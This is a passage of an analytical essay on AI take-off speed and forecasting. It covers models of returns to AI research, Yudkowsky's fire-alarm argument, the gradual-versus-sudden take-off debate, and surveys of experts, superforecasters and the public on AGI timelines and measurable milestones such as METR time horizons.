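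A single r may also leave out something important. In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. His model therefore has two kinds of returns, and the smaller one decides the outcome:

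r* = min(r_E, r_C)

The efficiency returns, r_E, measure how quickly AI gets more research out of the same computing power. The capability returns, r_C, measure how quickly AI learns to do the research tasks that still need people. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed supply of computing power over more and more tasks. Doubling times keep getting shorter only if r_E and r_C are both above 1.

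Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based partly on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The intervals are wide enough that either condition could fail. Progress accelerated indefinitely in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty he can trace to a single input comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so 49% may be too high.

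An r just above 1 would meet the formal definition of an explosion, but progress would accelerate only slowly. At 1.07, each doubling of the accumulated stock of research would eventually take about 95% as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the first five would take 55 months, compared with 60 at a steady pace.

### Three cases that start alike

Suppose AI ability doubles in the first 12 months, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before, where q is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. If q is not 1, the first n doublings take 12 · (1 − q^n)/(1 − q) months.

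| Each doubling takes | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 12 months | 21.6 | 29.3 | 40 | 54 |
| as long as the last | 12 months | 24 | 36 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 12 months | 26.4 | 43.7 | 89 | 312 |

The fastest and slowest cases are less than five months apart after two doublings and more than 21 years apart after ten. In the equation above, λ exceeds β by 0.32 when the factor is 0.8, and β exceeds λ by 0.26 when the factor is 1.2.

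Observers measure ability on a given date, and after two years it has multiplied by 4.9, 4.0 or 3.6 in the three cases. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range, so observers could not tell the cases apart from a single measurement of that quality. A series of measurements would help, because the growth rate is better established than the level. But when METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, about 0.8 times the earlier figure, so a revision to the test can look just like the first sign of a take-off.

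Experts have no great advantage over anyone else at this stage, because the difficulty lies in the data. Understanding compound growth helps later. Someone who sees ability double in the first year and expects the same absolute gain every year predicts a sixfold rise after five years. The actual rise is 32-fold if ability keeps doubling every year, and 14-fold even if each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last.

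In the fastest case, any number of doublings takes less than 60 months in total, so ability would become infinite by the end of the fifth year, which is impossible. Ord argues that the limit is likely to come from the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from one AI to the better AI it helps to build. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, ability stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. For example, if dA/dt = A · log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, but A remains finite.

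The eighth doubling in the fastest case would take two and a half months, less time than some current training runs. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, the acceleration would have to stop there, with ability at 128 times its starting level. Developers might avoid this limit by improving a model after training or by getting several doublings from one run.

### The fire-alarm argument

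Measurements may not give a clear early warning, and Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that no dramatic achievement will either. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Only three of eight groups of three students reacted, although at least one student in a group would report the smoke 98% of the time if each had a 75% chance of doing so and ignored the others. When a student was in the room with two actors who pretended not to care, the student responded only 10% of the time.

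Yudkowsky attributes this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so it is socially safe to leave. He expects many warning signs in AI but nothing that works like an alarm, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion, for example, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

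He also doubts that experts would know. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. The best-informed people are the ones who make a breakthrough, so anyone who knows less will think it is further away than it is. Researchers also judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels with today's tools, although a graduate student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years before.

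At one conference, most members of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other predicted that AI would not reach 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months it rose to around 70%.

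A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls remaining is 20. If human-level AI depends on insights that arrive at random, a sensible forecaster could still say "decades" just before it arrives. The steady growth of the time horizon suggests that measured progress has been more predictable than that, although nobody knows which horizon corresponds to human-level AI.

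The historical examples are weaker evidence than they first appear because Yudkowsky picked cases where the experts were wrong. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Grace (2021) challenges the fire alarm metaphor itself. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people accompanied by actors stayed in their seats even with a fire alarm ringing. Grace thinks people usually recognise dangers as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few individuals risk embarrassment by speaking first. Embarrassment delays this process but does not stop it. People came to accept that the Earth was round, for example, without a single event that convinced everyone.

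Events since 2017 fit Grace's account fairly well. No single achievement has produced agreement, but the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that leading scientists would keep treating such concerns as premature until very near the end, unless the end is in fact near.

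### Sudden or gradual

The fire-alarm essay is about whether people would recognise that human-level AI was close. They could also fail to recognise a gradual take-off, so the case for a sudden one needs separate arguments, which Yudkowsky gave in 2013. He argued that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains directly to improve its own hardware and algorithms, so its growth should be much steeper than that of human civilisation. He also sees no sign in human evolution that intelligence became steeply harder to improve, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

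Supporters of this view often point out that a fairly small change in brains separates chimpanzees from people, but only people build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon. Alexander (2023) explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky's side also thinks somebody might discover a new kind of AI that works far better than current methods, which would make forecasts based on the growth of computing power irrelevant.

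Christiano argues for a gradual take-off because a cruder version of something is usually easier to build, and so comes first. A crude version of human-level AI would be extremely useful, so it would transform the world before the finished version arrived. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the expected result as a world that already looks "pretty crazy" by the time human-level AI appears, after several years of very fast economic growth. Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons are a major exception, but he does not think chimpanzees are, because evolution never selected them for doing science, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every stage.

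Yudkowsky attributes another gradual view to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and the result has been roughly exponential growth. Any single AI would contribute only a tiny part of the world's research, so AI would raise the growth rate smoothly as it became cheaper and more common. Yet Hanson forecast a world economy that doubles every month to every year. He and Yudkowsky both expect changes far faster than any living person has seen, and they disagree mainly about whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else.

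Physical production could slow even a very intelligent AI. Alexander imagines taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome, where it would take centuries to develop the steel, plastics and microchip industries needed to build it. The usual reply is that a sufficiently clever AI would find shortcuts, but Alexander doubts that people are clever enough to judge whether it would. Production is less of a constraint on software, which needs no new factories, although testing it still takes computing power.

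People who expected a gradual take-off have been more accurate so far. Useful but flawed AI systems arrived well before human-level AI, and the leading companies already use them to write most of their code. This is weaker evidence about the final stretch, where the feedback would be strongest. Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to Mount Everest, whose slopes have no sudden jumps but would still be terrifying to ski down.

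### What specialists expect

Most specialists have given a very fast take-off a low but substantial probability. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. Respondents estimated the probability that, once AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, it would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30.

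| Group | Median probability within 2 years | Median probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |

The group most committed to building human-level AI expected the fastest take-off. It also had the highest response rate, 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association, so its views strongly influence the overall figure.

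When AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, their median probability for the two-year question was again 10%. AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of those who answered, 29% chose a probability above 60%, 21% said the chance was about even, and the other half thought it was lower. Some researchers may accept the argument but expect the explosion to take longer than two years. Many may also never have thought much about either question.

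More recent forecasts concern AI self-improvement itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, as a clue to how soon it could happen. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so each problem is worth almost seven points. Still, the experts had allowed five years for a result that took weeks or months, much like the panel that Yudkowsky questioned.

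Forecasters can come to expect an earlier take-off and a slower one at the same time, as the AI Futures Project did in 2026. The group brought forward its dates for the Automated Coder that year. In August it also changed its model to include the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. This made its predicted take-off somewhat slower and very fast take-offs less likely. One member, Brendan Halstead, went further and assumed a 25% chance that unknown delays would make take-off last at least six months.

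AI Impacts, like Müller and Bostrom, asked only specialists about take-off. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask the public about one possible consequence, by having them forecast the first year in which three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The public's median was the end of 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. That answer depends on investors and company law as well as AI, and it doesn't show how long the public thinks take-off would last.

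### Whether AI is speeding up AI research already

AI companies now give AI a large share of their research work. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight, and by August it did 26%. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all their technical work. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

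AI can do a large share of the work without making the whole job much faster. If AI instantly completes 26% of the work and people do the rest at their old pace, the job goes only 1.35 times as fast. Even at 80%, it goes only five times as fast. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain, and experiments may have to wait for computing power whether people or AI design them.

Google DeepMind's reports are a useful check because they concern AI progress itself. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, thought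 AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

These two statements may be compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a growing share of the research while progress keeps its usual pace, as it would with an r near 1. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen an improvement that came after the October report, or overestimated AI's contribution, as the developers in METR's study did.

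Staff estimates suggest much faster change. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic employees estimated in surveys that the speed-up in coding was 1.25-fold and, seven months later, fourfold. Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026 was twofold, with the gain above 1 doubling every five months. He thinks the Automated Coder milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, which would take about 21 months to reach at that rate. If the true speed-up were only 1.04-fold, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it would take 44 months. An error about the present level matters more here than for the time horizon, because a small change in the speed-up can multiply the gain above 1 many times over.

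METR's time horizon is also growing faster than it used to. The start of a take-off would look like this, but so would companies spending more or finding a better training method. The acceleration that Epoch AI found began in 2024, before AI was doing much of the research.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and the AIs that do research. The companies hold most of that information and publish only part of it, so outside experts, like the public, have to forecast take-off without the rest.

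## Dates for human-level AI: the public has often said sooner

Researchers usually estimate when human-level AI will arrive by asking people. Meikle's participants gave earlier dates than the experts, and three larger surveys of non-experts have suggested the same pattern, even though exponential growth bias should make the public's dates late. But in a fourth survey, most people in Sweden thought AI would never do every job as well as people.

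### One question for experts and readers

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked experts and non-experts the same question within three weeks in early 2017. The experts were 200 authors from leading AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists. The 548 non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. They all estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is Müller and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI.

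| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics specialists | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |

The experts' 90% dates are rough, because the only choices beyond 2100 were "after 2100" and "never". The readers also expected more occupations to be at risk of automation within two decades, an average of 36.5 out of 70, compared with 31.1 for the AI researchers and 29.0 for the robotics specialists.

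These readers did not represent the general public. About 85% had a degree, and all had found the survey through an article about an AI program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. People who thought AI was overrated would have been less likely to finish the article and click the survey link.

### An even chance by 2026

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had a better sample. In June 2018, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them, selected to match the population in age, gender, race and education. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports how likely respondents thought it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

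Zhang and Dafoe also compared these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, as that survey had done. The public's average reached 50% in 2026, and the researchers' in 2061.

The 54% is partly a result of how Zhang and Dafoe handled missing answers. About 13% of people said they didn't know, and Zhang and Dafoe replaced these answers with the overall average, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. That average was 54%, based on the counts in the Center's *Appendix B*. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a lower figure and fewer than half gave a higher one, so the median respondent was someone who had said they didn't know. Among people who gave an answer, the median was in the 40 to 60% band. The correction is small, but it makes 54% look less like a considered judgment.

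### Two years to AGI

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the earliest dates of all. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 American adults guessed how many years it would take to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence. The median guess was two years for AGI (2025) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (2028). At the end of 2023, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected AGI in 2032.

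The AIMS survey did not define "AGI", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", because the Sentience Institute, which runs it, wanted to record what people already took the terms to mean. Experts use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, but participants expected them to arrive three years apart. They also expected superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI, which leaves no time for a take-off between the two.

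The medians leave out everyone who answered "never". If a fifth of people give that answer, the median of the rest is the 40th percentile of the whole sample, so the published figures overstate how soon the public expected human-level AI.

### Most Swedes said never

In a Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), about 72% of participants thought AI development would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 13% expected it within ten years. Participants first said whether it would happen, and those who thought it would then chose a period. The survey invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did.

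The answer format probably explains part of the contrast with the American surveys. In 2018, an American who thought human-level AI was unlikely could move a slider to 30%, which still raised the average. The Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not", and someone who thinks an event is 30% likely would presumably choose "will not". "All types of jobs" is also a higher bar than "almost all tasks".

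Still, 34% of the Swedes expected superintelligent machines that people cannot control, while 28% expected machines that could do every job. Some of them therefore expected machines that could outwit humanity but not do every human job, which makes sense if they imagined a superintelligence without a body.

### How much the experts' dates depend on the question

AI researchers' answers can change more with the wording of the question than they differ from the public's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares three surveys of people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. For one question, respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For another, respondents estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about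 what would be feasible, whether or not anyone used machines that way.

| Year of survey | Researchers | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates researchers gave for machines doing every job are 69 to 104 years later than the dates for machines doing every task. They should be no later, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. The researchers who gave dates for all jobs had first considered four occupations, including surgeon, and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without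 major disruption.

Another difference in question format doubled the time forecast. In 2023, some researchers named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of human-level AI, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for years that the survey had chosen, and their combined answer was 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the result also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and how they combine the curves.

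*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked 289 researchers in 2019 when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost the same date as for every task. Replacing "tasks" with "jobs", however, moved the date by about three-quarters of a century. Researchers' dates seem to depend more on the mental picture a question suggests than on how much the machines would have to do.

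The researchers' date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and another 13 years earlier by 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and such a striking product may have influenced specialists too. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 49 of the 2016 participants again in 2019, their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although a change that size could be chance in such a small group.

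According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates of when AGI will arrive in recent years, but many experts still expect a long wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

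### Why the public might say sooner

Missing definitions could explain much of the AIMS result. Someone who thinks of AGI as a better ChatGPT would expect it within two years. But Walsh's readers and experts had the same definition, and the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI were still at least 22 years apart.

Zhang and Dafoe's comparison was less exact, because the researchers surveyed in 2016 had judged a stricter definition than the public did in 2018. They argued that this did not matter much, partly because a 2017 pilot had given similar results. Zhang recalled in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the pilot had used the researchers' definition. But the pilot's published wording is much easier to meet, since it only requires computers to "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", so the pilot cannot rule out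 an effect of the definition.

The 2019 survey of researchers is better evidence because its definition is close to the public's, though slightly harder to meet because it compares machines with people paid to do each task. The researchers' date was 2060 and the public's was 2026, and the small difference in definitions can't explain most of that 34-year gap. The question format can't explain it either, because the American public gave probabilities for set years, which produces later dates among researchers.

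People may also answer "50%" to mean they have no idea. If everyone did this for the earliest year in a questionnaire, the group's 50% date would be that year, whatever the event. The earliest year in Zhang and Dafoe's survey was 2028, close to the public's combined date of 2026, so such answers may have affected the result.

The rest of the survey supports this suspicion. Respondents also estimated how likely 13 problems with AI were to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. The average probability, calculated from the answer counts, was between 54 and 71% for every problem, from critical failures of AI systems to surveillance. High-level machine intelligence, at 54%, was rated as likely as the least likely problem. It looks as though many people would have given a little over 50% to almost anything AI might do in the next decade.

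This cannot be the whole explanation. Two-fifths of the respondents put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 above 60%, while just over a quarter put it below 40%. And Walsh's readers chose dates for fixed probabilities, so they could not default to 50%.

Unrepresentative samples are an even weaker explanation. They could have affected Walsh's result, but the two American surveys matched their participants to the population, and those participants gave early dates too.

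The influence of films and news reports is harder to assess. The Sentience Institute lists science fiction and the mass media among the sources of public concern about AI, but people can worry about something without expecting it soon. Walsh's readers had just read about an AI victory, and AIMS took place during the excitement over ChatGPT, but the Swedes had lived through the same excitement and mostly said "never". A proper test would ask the same question of people who had seen a lot of this material and similar people who had not.

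The remaining explanation is that researchers know about obstacles that others don't. Zhang suggested in the podcast that the public may not understand what AI research involves. If so, people with technical training should expect human-level AI later, and in the 2018 survey they did, somewhat. The 195 respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave a median 50% chance of it by 2028, compared with 54% for everyone else. Both groups said 70% for 2038, but for 2068 those with the degrees said 73% and everyone else said 88%.

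But these graduates' predictions were still much closer to the general public's than to those of AI researchers. The difference may come from experience of AI research itself, since an engineer who builds bridges knows little about training a neural network. Researchers who know the obstacles also disagree about the date. Those who took their first degrees in Asia expected human-level AI much sooner than those who took them in North America, although both groups publish at the same conferences.

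### The 2018 definition in December 2026

The American public gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by a year that is now almost over. Whether it has arrived depends on how well AI meets each part of Zhang and Dafoe's definition.

High-level machine intelligence exists when "machines are able to perform" the tasks. Robots count as well as chatbots, and a different machine could do each task. Because the machines only have to be able to do the work, the definition could be met while most people still have their jobs.

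The machines must be capable of "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today", and AI is not yet. Robots cannot yet rewire an old house, look after a confused patient or clean an unfamiliar hotel room as reliably as people can. Nobody has a complete list of economically relevant tasks, but physical work must make up more than a tenth of them, so AI would fail the 90% threshold in the 2019 version.

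They must also be "better than the median human (today) at each task". This is a low bar for skilled work, because the median adult cannot write a computer program or translate a contract into Japanese. The bar is much higher for ordinary work, since most adults can cook a meal and tidy a kitchen. They must meet the bar at every task, so being very good at mathematics cannot make up for misreading a clock.

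The definition's only example of a task is "asking subtle common-sense questions such as those that travel agents would ask". In 2017, Walsh still named common-sense reasoning as one of the basic problems facing the field. Chatbots are now good at asking such questions, and when asked to plan a holiday they will usually ask about the budget, the dates and whether children are coming.

Finally, respondents were told to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as jury service. This makes the standard for human-level AI slightly easier to meet, because machines don't have to do those tasks.

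High-level machine intelligence does not exist yet because AI still falls short at physical work. Whether AI meets the standard for computer work is a close call. It is better than the median adult at most of that work, but it was still weak at visual computer use in January.

A 50% chance by 2026 leaves an equal chance that it happens later or not at all. Researchers gave 2060 for nearly the same definition, so the public's date will have been closer if high-level machine intelligence arrives before 2043, the midpoint. Progress since 2018 makes this look likely. The researchers have also moved in the public's direction. In 2023, their date for the harder standard of every task was 2047.

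The AIMS forecasts cannot be scored without a definition of AGI. The median participant expected AGI to arrive in 2025, and nobody can show that anyone who says it did is wrong.

### Whether the public had good reasons

An early date can be right by luck. Most of Meikle's participants did not know what computers could already do, so they were probably not extrapolating from past achievements. The answers in the other surveys are also hard to reconcile. Someone with a clear picture of AI progress would not expect AGI three years before human-level AI, or rate a dozen unrelated problems as all slightly more likely than not.

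Computers had improved enormously in people's lifetimes, often faster than the experts of the day expected, and some people may have seen no reason for this to stop. This rough trend extrapolation was sound, and it would have served them better than a detailed knowledge of what AI could not do in 2017. The surveys don't show how many people reasoned this way, because they recorded only dates and probabilities.

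If the public's earlier dates turn out to be closer, the experts will have made the worse forecast despite having better reasons for it. Walsh named three areas in which AI and robotics still struggled in 2017: manipulating objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language. He was right about all three, and manipulation is still difficult, but language models made huge progress on the other two within about six years. Specialists who can list the unsolved problems may assume that each will take as long again to solve as people have already spent on it.

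Researchers also seem to have made little use of their own experience when forecasting. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how far their area had come towards human level since they began working in it. At the same average pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Asked directly in the same survey, researchers forecast 24 years for all tasks and 93 years for all jobs. Even the 19-year figure assumes no acceleration, although 60% of the researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

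People who expect human-level AI soon for good reasons should also expect AI to reach intermediate milestones soon. Forecasts of specific, measurable abilities are therefore a better test of the public's understanding than a date for human-level AI.

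## Measurable milestones: the public expects slower progress than experts

The public usually expects less progress than experts do on measurable outcomes, such as benchmark scores or the share of working hours in which people use AI. The best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. About once a month, the Institute puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

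### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys, or waves. The Institute wanted experts whom a government might consult about AI. It invited highly cited AI researchers, people who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading models, and research staff at policy institutes. At least one wave was completed by 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

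This definition of an expert is broader than in earlier surveys, which mostly questioned conference authors, and it includes people who have never trained a model. The broader definition made little difference to the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert and found 32 significant differences, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

The 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them. Most of the 1,400 members of the public had taken an active part in the Institute's earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid research participants. The Institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended at high school.

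People with strong views on AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, so the Institute weighted the answers. In the first wave, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. The Institute gave less weight to experts with ties to effective altruism and more to lab employees. It weighted the public's answers to match the American population in age, gender, race, income, education and party, and left the superforecasters' answers unweighted. The weighting did not change the main results, but it cannot correct for the public panel having many more people with forecasting practice than the American population does.

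Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. In the first three waves, the median time spent on each survey was 90 minutes for superforecasters, 44 for experts and 29 for the public. Before answering, participants see background information and, where one exists, the current value of whatever they are forecasting. For most quantities, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

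### Where the public and the experts differ

| Forecast | Starting value shown | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |

The FrontierMath question covers the benchmark's first three tiers and leaves out the harder Tier 4. Problems in the first three tiers might take a doctoral student several days. In a competition at MIT, teams of strong mathematics students and specialists averaged 19% on a sample of these problems, the same as the AI score that the panel saw.

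The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press, and the public gave 22%. Experts gave a 63% chance that it would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and the public gave 43%.

Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no significant difference in the other 9%. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, since most questions covered several years or percentiles, so the pattern is weaker than it looks. The groups also overlap a lot. In a random pairing of one expert and one member of the public, the expert would give the faster forecast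 about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. A quarter of the experts expected AI to assist with 9% of work hours or less, which is below the public's median.

Experts and the public disagreed most about how fast progress could plausibly be. For the share of ride-hailing trips that would be driverless in 2030, the typical expert's 25th percentile was 8% and the public's was 5%. Their 75th percentiles were 35% and 20%, respectively. Members of the public also gave narrower ranges relative to how much they disagreed with one another, so many of them gave little probability to outcomes far from their own central forecast.

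The answers to one question look very much like exponential growth bias. Asked what share of the sales of recently approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, the public said 2.5% for 2027 and the experts said 1.6%. For 2030, the two groups' medians did not differ significantly. For 2040, the public said 15% and the experts said 25%. The public expected a sixfold rise over the 13 years, and the experts expected almost 16-fold. A person who thinks in equal yearly steps would produce this pattern, starting too high and finishing too low. But the correct answer is unknown, and superforecasters said 45% for 2040.

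That answer was unusual for the superforecasters, who agreed with the experts on 69% of the 68 forecasts and expected less progress on 26%. Their median for driverless ride-hailing was 8%, even lower than the public's.

The gap between expert and public forecasts of AI's use in science is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. In the text, Murphy and colleagues write that the public expected about two-thirds as much use of AI in research papers as experts did, roughly 20% of papers compared with 30%. Their footnotes give 27 to 30% for the public, depending on the field, and 32 to 37% for experts.

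### Nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about society in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists spread their probability over levels of impact, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is electricity and level 10 is the rise of humans. Among the people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

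| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters almost caught up with the experts, while the public's forecasts hardly changed. During these months, the longest time horizon that METR had measured rose from a few hours to about twelve. Most members of the public either had not heard about this progress or did not think it affected the long run. However, about three-quarters of individual experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first forecast, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

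The same wave included a question on whether most of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the question's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

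The median expert put the chance of AGI at 80%. If AGI happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all of these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. The superforecasters also put the chance of AGI at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

### When AI will do eight-hour tasks

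Respondents in the eighth wave also predicted when an AI would achieve 80% success, as measured by METR, on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. When the survey opened, the longest task length at which any AI had achieved 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes

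log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.415 doublings

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons follow a similar trend to 50% horizons, so METR's doubling times should roughly apply. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the rate since 2023, the rise will take 316 days and end in early March 2027. At the rate since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, it will take 473 days and end in August 2027. METR's error range for the faster rate is 107 to 161 days, which would put the earlier date between January and May 2027.

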